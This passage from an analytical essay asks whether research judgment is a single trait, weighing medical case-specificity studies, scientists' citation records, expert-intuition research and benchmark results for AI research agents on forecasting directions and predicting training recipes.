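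Schauber and colleagues showed that even a single trait can produce this pattern. They simulated 5,000 exams, each with 300 people and 100 questions. The chance of a correct answer depended only on the person's one ability and the question's difficulty. On average, differences between people accounted for 2.5% of the variation in answers and differences between questions for 25%, leaving 72.5% unexplained. Researchers would probably have called the unexplained variation case specificity, but it was large because one right or wrong answer contains very little information about ability. Over all 100 questions, the formula above gives a reliability of about 0.78.

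Real exams suggest that much of the inconsistency occurs within cases. *How specific is case specificity?* (2006) analyzed three Canadian licensing exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, most with several questions. The variance from students doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular questions was 0.1106, compared with 0.0195 for whole cases, so knowing a lot about one disease can't be the main explanation for the inconsistency. A comparable research agent would make both excellent and terrible decisions within the same project. The medical result doesn't show how much of this inconsistency is luck, because students answered each question only once.

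A study of practical skills is closer to a test of the four accounts. *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance* (2008) used 350 third-year students' scores for history taking, physical examination and communication in each of five cases. This is a multitrait-multimethod matrix in which the cases are the methods. In the statistical model that fitted best, the three skills were unrelated, while the case factors correlated with one another. The skills accounted for about half of the explained variation. So a student who took a good history in one case tended to do so in others, but wasn't especially likely to be good at examining patients.

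That is some support for separate abilities, but the correlated case factors mean that something general also affected performance across cases. Talking to a patient and examining one are also more obviously different than choosing an experiment and interpreting it, so research skills may be more closely related than clinical ones.

### Scientists whose papers keep getting cited

Scientists don't seem to get better at producing highly cited papers with experience. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examined the publication records of scientists in seven disciplines and measured each paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between.

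They explained this with a simple model:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the luck of each paper, which follows the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a factor specific to the scientist. If two scientists have equally lucky projects and one has three times the Q, that scientist's paper gets three times as many citations. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, so that good and bad luck would tend to cancel. They found that Q was stable over a career and helped predict later citations and prizes.

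On a log scale, the model adds a personal part to a part that varies from paper to paper, much like the split between agent variance and agent-by-task variance. This helps reconcile the model with case specificity, because a personal factor that is hard to see in any one project can still be clear over a whole career. If a stable personal factor accounts for 20% of the variation between papers, two papers by the same scientist will correlate at 0.2, but an average over 50 papers will have a reliability of about 0.93.

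But Q includes anything that stays with a scientist and attracts citations, such as a famous name, good students and large grants. Early success can bring all of these, which makes the advantage last. Prizes don't separate judgment from fame either, because fame can also influence prize committees. Since many scientists stay in one field, a stable Q doesn't show that their judgment would transfer to an unfamiliar field.

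AI agents allow a cleaner test. Evaluators could give every agent the same budget, hide which agent produced each result, and estimate a personal factor for each agent across many projects. Reputation and resources couldn't explain differences in that factor, although general ability still could.

### When experience leads to good intuition

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives a reason to expect uneven judgment. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying people's errors, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions were often good. They agreed that expert intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. An expert's confidence isn't a good guide to whether the intuition is reliable,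 because people can feel certain when neither condition holds.

Some parts of a job can meet these conditions while others don't. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors, who may be good at judging accounts but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Research is similarly mixed. Someone who trains small models every day soon learns which settings cause a run to fail, but a researcher who chooses a new direction every three years gets little feedback, and much of it depends on luck and on what other people do.

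Language models learn from a large written record as well as from their own attempts, so they don't need a career of practice to learn a pattern. But the record contains more examples of some decisions than others, and few examples of what would have happened if researchers had chosen differently. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that an agent's judgment will be better where experiments are quick and their results are regular. This difference could make tactical and strategic judgment look like separate traits even if the agent learned both in the same way.

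### Four kinds of research decision

Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSci*, tested the same AI systems on four kinds of decision. The benchmark has 500 tasks, 125 of each kind, in four areas: language-model agents, fine-tuning, retrieval (having models look up documents) and image or video generation. Each system had to do one of the following:

- Find the main bottleneck in an area and say what solving it would make possible.
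- Predict which direction would gain momentum.
- Rank research options for a team with a plan to make.
- Choose a suitable conference for a project, along with alternatives.

Systems couldn't search the web and could consult only papers from before a cutoff, which was September 30 or December 31, 2025 for most tasks. Language models and human experts used later papers to prepare the hidden answers. Four language models each worked in five set-ups: alone, with a search tool, and in three research-agent designs.

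Tian and colleagues scored how well an answer matched the later developments, a measure they call future-target alignment. The table gives each model's average over the five set-ups.

| | Bottlenecks | Directions | Planning | Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-3 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

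GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B beat the other two models on three kinds of decision and lost to both on the fourth, conferences. This reversal is weak evidence against a single trait, because unrelated rankings of four models would put opposite pairs in the top two one time in six. The order of the set-ups also changed, but for 12 of the 16 combinations of model and decision, the best set-up led the next by no more than 0.02, so many of those changes mean little.

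The scoring also differs between columns. For bottlenecks and directions, the score measures how similar the answer's text is to the hidden answer, so a wrong answer on the right topic can score fairly well. One answer about directions scored 0.638 for alignment with all of its main claims matching the hidden ones, and an answer on another task got the same score with no matching claims. Planning scores depend on the order of the options, and half of the conference score depends on naming the right group of conferences.

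A second score, prediction factuality, uses the same formula for every kind of decision. It combines the share of the model's claims that the hidden answer supports with the share of the hidden answer's claims that the model covers. GPT-5.2 ranked first or second on all four kinds of decision, while Qwen3-235B ranked first on bottlenecks (0.84) and last on conferences (0.53). A variance decomposition of the models' average scores gives a reliability of about 0.35 for one kind of decision and 0.68 for all four together.

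Those figures fit a common core with large task-specific parts, but four models are too few to rule out an agent variance of zero. The common part may also reflect answer length rather than judgment, since a longer answer has more chances to cover a hidden claim. GPT-5.2 wrote the longest answers for every kind of decision and had the highest average factuality, while GLM-4.6 wrote the shortest and had the lowest.

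### Good evidence, wrong decision

The research-agent set-ups were better at connecting their decisions to evidence than at making the right decisions. Compared with the search-tool set-up, they raised the score for traceable evidence by 0.051 on average. Compared with the models working alone, they raised persuasiveness, a prediction of how human reviewers would rate an answer, by 0.050. They raised factuality by only 0.020 and alignment by 0.022. Across all 10,000 answers, the rank correlation between persuasiveness and alignment was just 0.089.

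In one planning task, an agent based on Qwen3-235B scored 0.892 for traceability and 0.200 for alignment. It noticed that the tools for evaluating embodied agents (those that act in a physical or simulated world) were immature, so it ranked work on such evaluation last. In the hidden answer, that work ranked first for the same reason. An agent can evidently find the right fact but fail at the separate step of deciding what to do about it.

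Tian and colleagues call this "evidence-decision decoupling" and sort the errors into four types. An agent may answer at the wrong level of detail, confuse a cause with a symptom, recommend the wrong kind of action, or choose a step that is too early or too late. In a separate sample of answers from Qwen3-235B, those with more severe errors tended to have lower alignment scores (a rank correlation of -0.61). This is less informative than a correlation between independent measures, because the error ratings and the alignment score are both based on comparing the answer with the same hidden decision.

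The intervention by Tian and colleagues is better evidence. It added checks between gathering the evidence and writing the answer, such as making the agent separate failures from their underlying causes before naming a bottleneck. Average factuality rose by 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.038 to 0.064) and alignment by 0.028 (0.015 to 0.040). The answers with the worst initial errors improved most, though one would expect some improvement there by chance. The overall gain suggests that the agents' weakness lay partly in how they used evidence they had already found.

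These results don't establish that evidence-gathering and decision-making are separate traits. Because the checks were different for each kind of decision, the results also don't show whether learning one check would help an agent with the others. All of these scores measure agreement with what the field did next, although the field may have chosen badly.

### Predicting which training recipe will work

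*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a much narrower skill. Each of its 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it, and the test-taker predicts which recipe will give the best result. Ren and colleagues measured the actual outcome of every option by running each recipe ten times, and they kept only questions where the best recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two.

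In about a third of the questions, the recipes differ only in the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training). In another third, they differ only in the architecture (the network's structure). In the rest, both can vary. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows six of the 16 models.

| | Optimizer | Architecture | Both vary | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
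| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 58% | 85% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 61% | 81% | 76.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 48% | 83% | 72.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 38% | 77% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 52% | 58% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 49% | 37% | 45.6% |

Ten human researchers averaged 51.0% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best of them scored 66.0%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 14 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on optimizer questions but 14 points lower on architecture questions, where it did little better than guessing. Across the 16 models, optimizer accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on questions where both the optimizer and the architecture vary, but only 0.47 with architecture accuracy. Each score covers more than 160 questions, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This pattern would be hard to explain with a single trait, even within this one narrow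 skill.

The high correlation may come from a single piece of knowledge. Ren and colleagues wrote a decision rule based largely on how far each recipe would move the network's weights during training. It was right on 78.2% of the questions, slightly more than any language model, though they developed it using the same benchmark. An agent that knew this rule would appear to have excellent judgment about optimizers, but the rule would not help it choose a research problem.

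The models also didn't adapt well when the dataset changed. In 25 pairs of questions, Ren and colleagues kept the same three recipes and changed only the dataset, which made a different recipe the best one. The 13 models they tested picked the same recipe both times in 76% to 100% of pairs. None got both answers right in more than 12% of pairs, about the same as guessing (11%).

Written advice, however, helped a weaker model. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 compile a list of principles from practice questions. With up to 20 of them in its instructions, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 67.6% on a sample of the benchmark, without further training. Claude Opus 5 gained little, presumably because it already knew most of the principles. Much of what the benchmark measures therefore seems to be specific knowledge, as in the medical studies where experts had better hypotheses but not a better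 method. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that small networks and artificial data are a narrow test, so larger experiments might show a different pattern.

### Producing ideas and evaluating them

An agent may be better at judging research than at proposing it. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted benchmark scores from descriptions of experiments with an average error of 13.6, compared with 19.6 for expert forecasters. The agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly rejected their own papers but couldn't fix them. Those in *IdeaTaste* often knew of a problem and a method but, unlike human researchers, didn't combine them.

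Whether producing and evaluating research are separate abilities depends on whether the agents that evaluate well are also the ones that produce well. A gap in performance between the two tasks doesn't show that the abilities are separate. For example, most people recognize a good melody more easily than they can write one, but the best composers may also be the best critics.

*rTaste* provides the closest evidence. Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest share of proposals that were sound, valuable and new, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest. Yet after adjusting for their different pass rates, both models predicted results about equally well. This is consistent with proposing research and forecasting results being separate abilities. But each model forecast the results of its own experiments, and Muse Spark's may have been easier to predict. It would be fairer to have every model forecast the same experiments.

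Training studies could provide stronger evidence. If training models only to judge research also improved the experiments they proposed, that would support a shared underlying ability. If only their judging improved, separate abilities would be more likely.

### Which account does the evidence favor?

The evidence modestly favors a common core with large task-specific parts. It is strongest against a single trait that dominates every kind of research decision. *ArchitectureIQ* found large reversals in which model did better on closely related questions. Similarly, human clinicians were inconsistent from case to case, and ratings in assessment centres clustered by exercise.

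The case for a shared core is weaker. In *ForeSci*, factuality carried over somewhat from one kind of decision to another, and a stable personal factor affects how much scientists' work is cited. But long answers could explain the carryover in factuality, reputation could explain the citation factor, and general ability could contribute to both. If an evaluator accounted for these and found nothing left in common, "research judgment" would be only a label for several separate capabilities, although those could still be worth measuring.

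It remains plausible that research judgment is several abilities rather than one. The clinical skills study supports this view, as do hints that agents can evaluate research without being able to produce it. Distinguishing separate abilities from a common core would require scoring a large set of agents on choosing, designing, interpreting and stopping across the same topics, and no study covered here has done that. Until one does, it is safest to treat an overall score as an index its designers constructed, and to report the score for each skill and the weights used to combine them.
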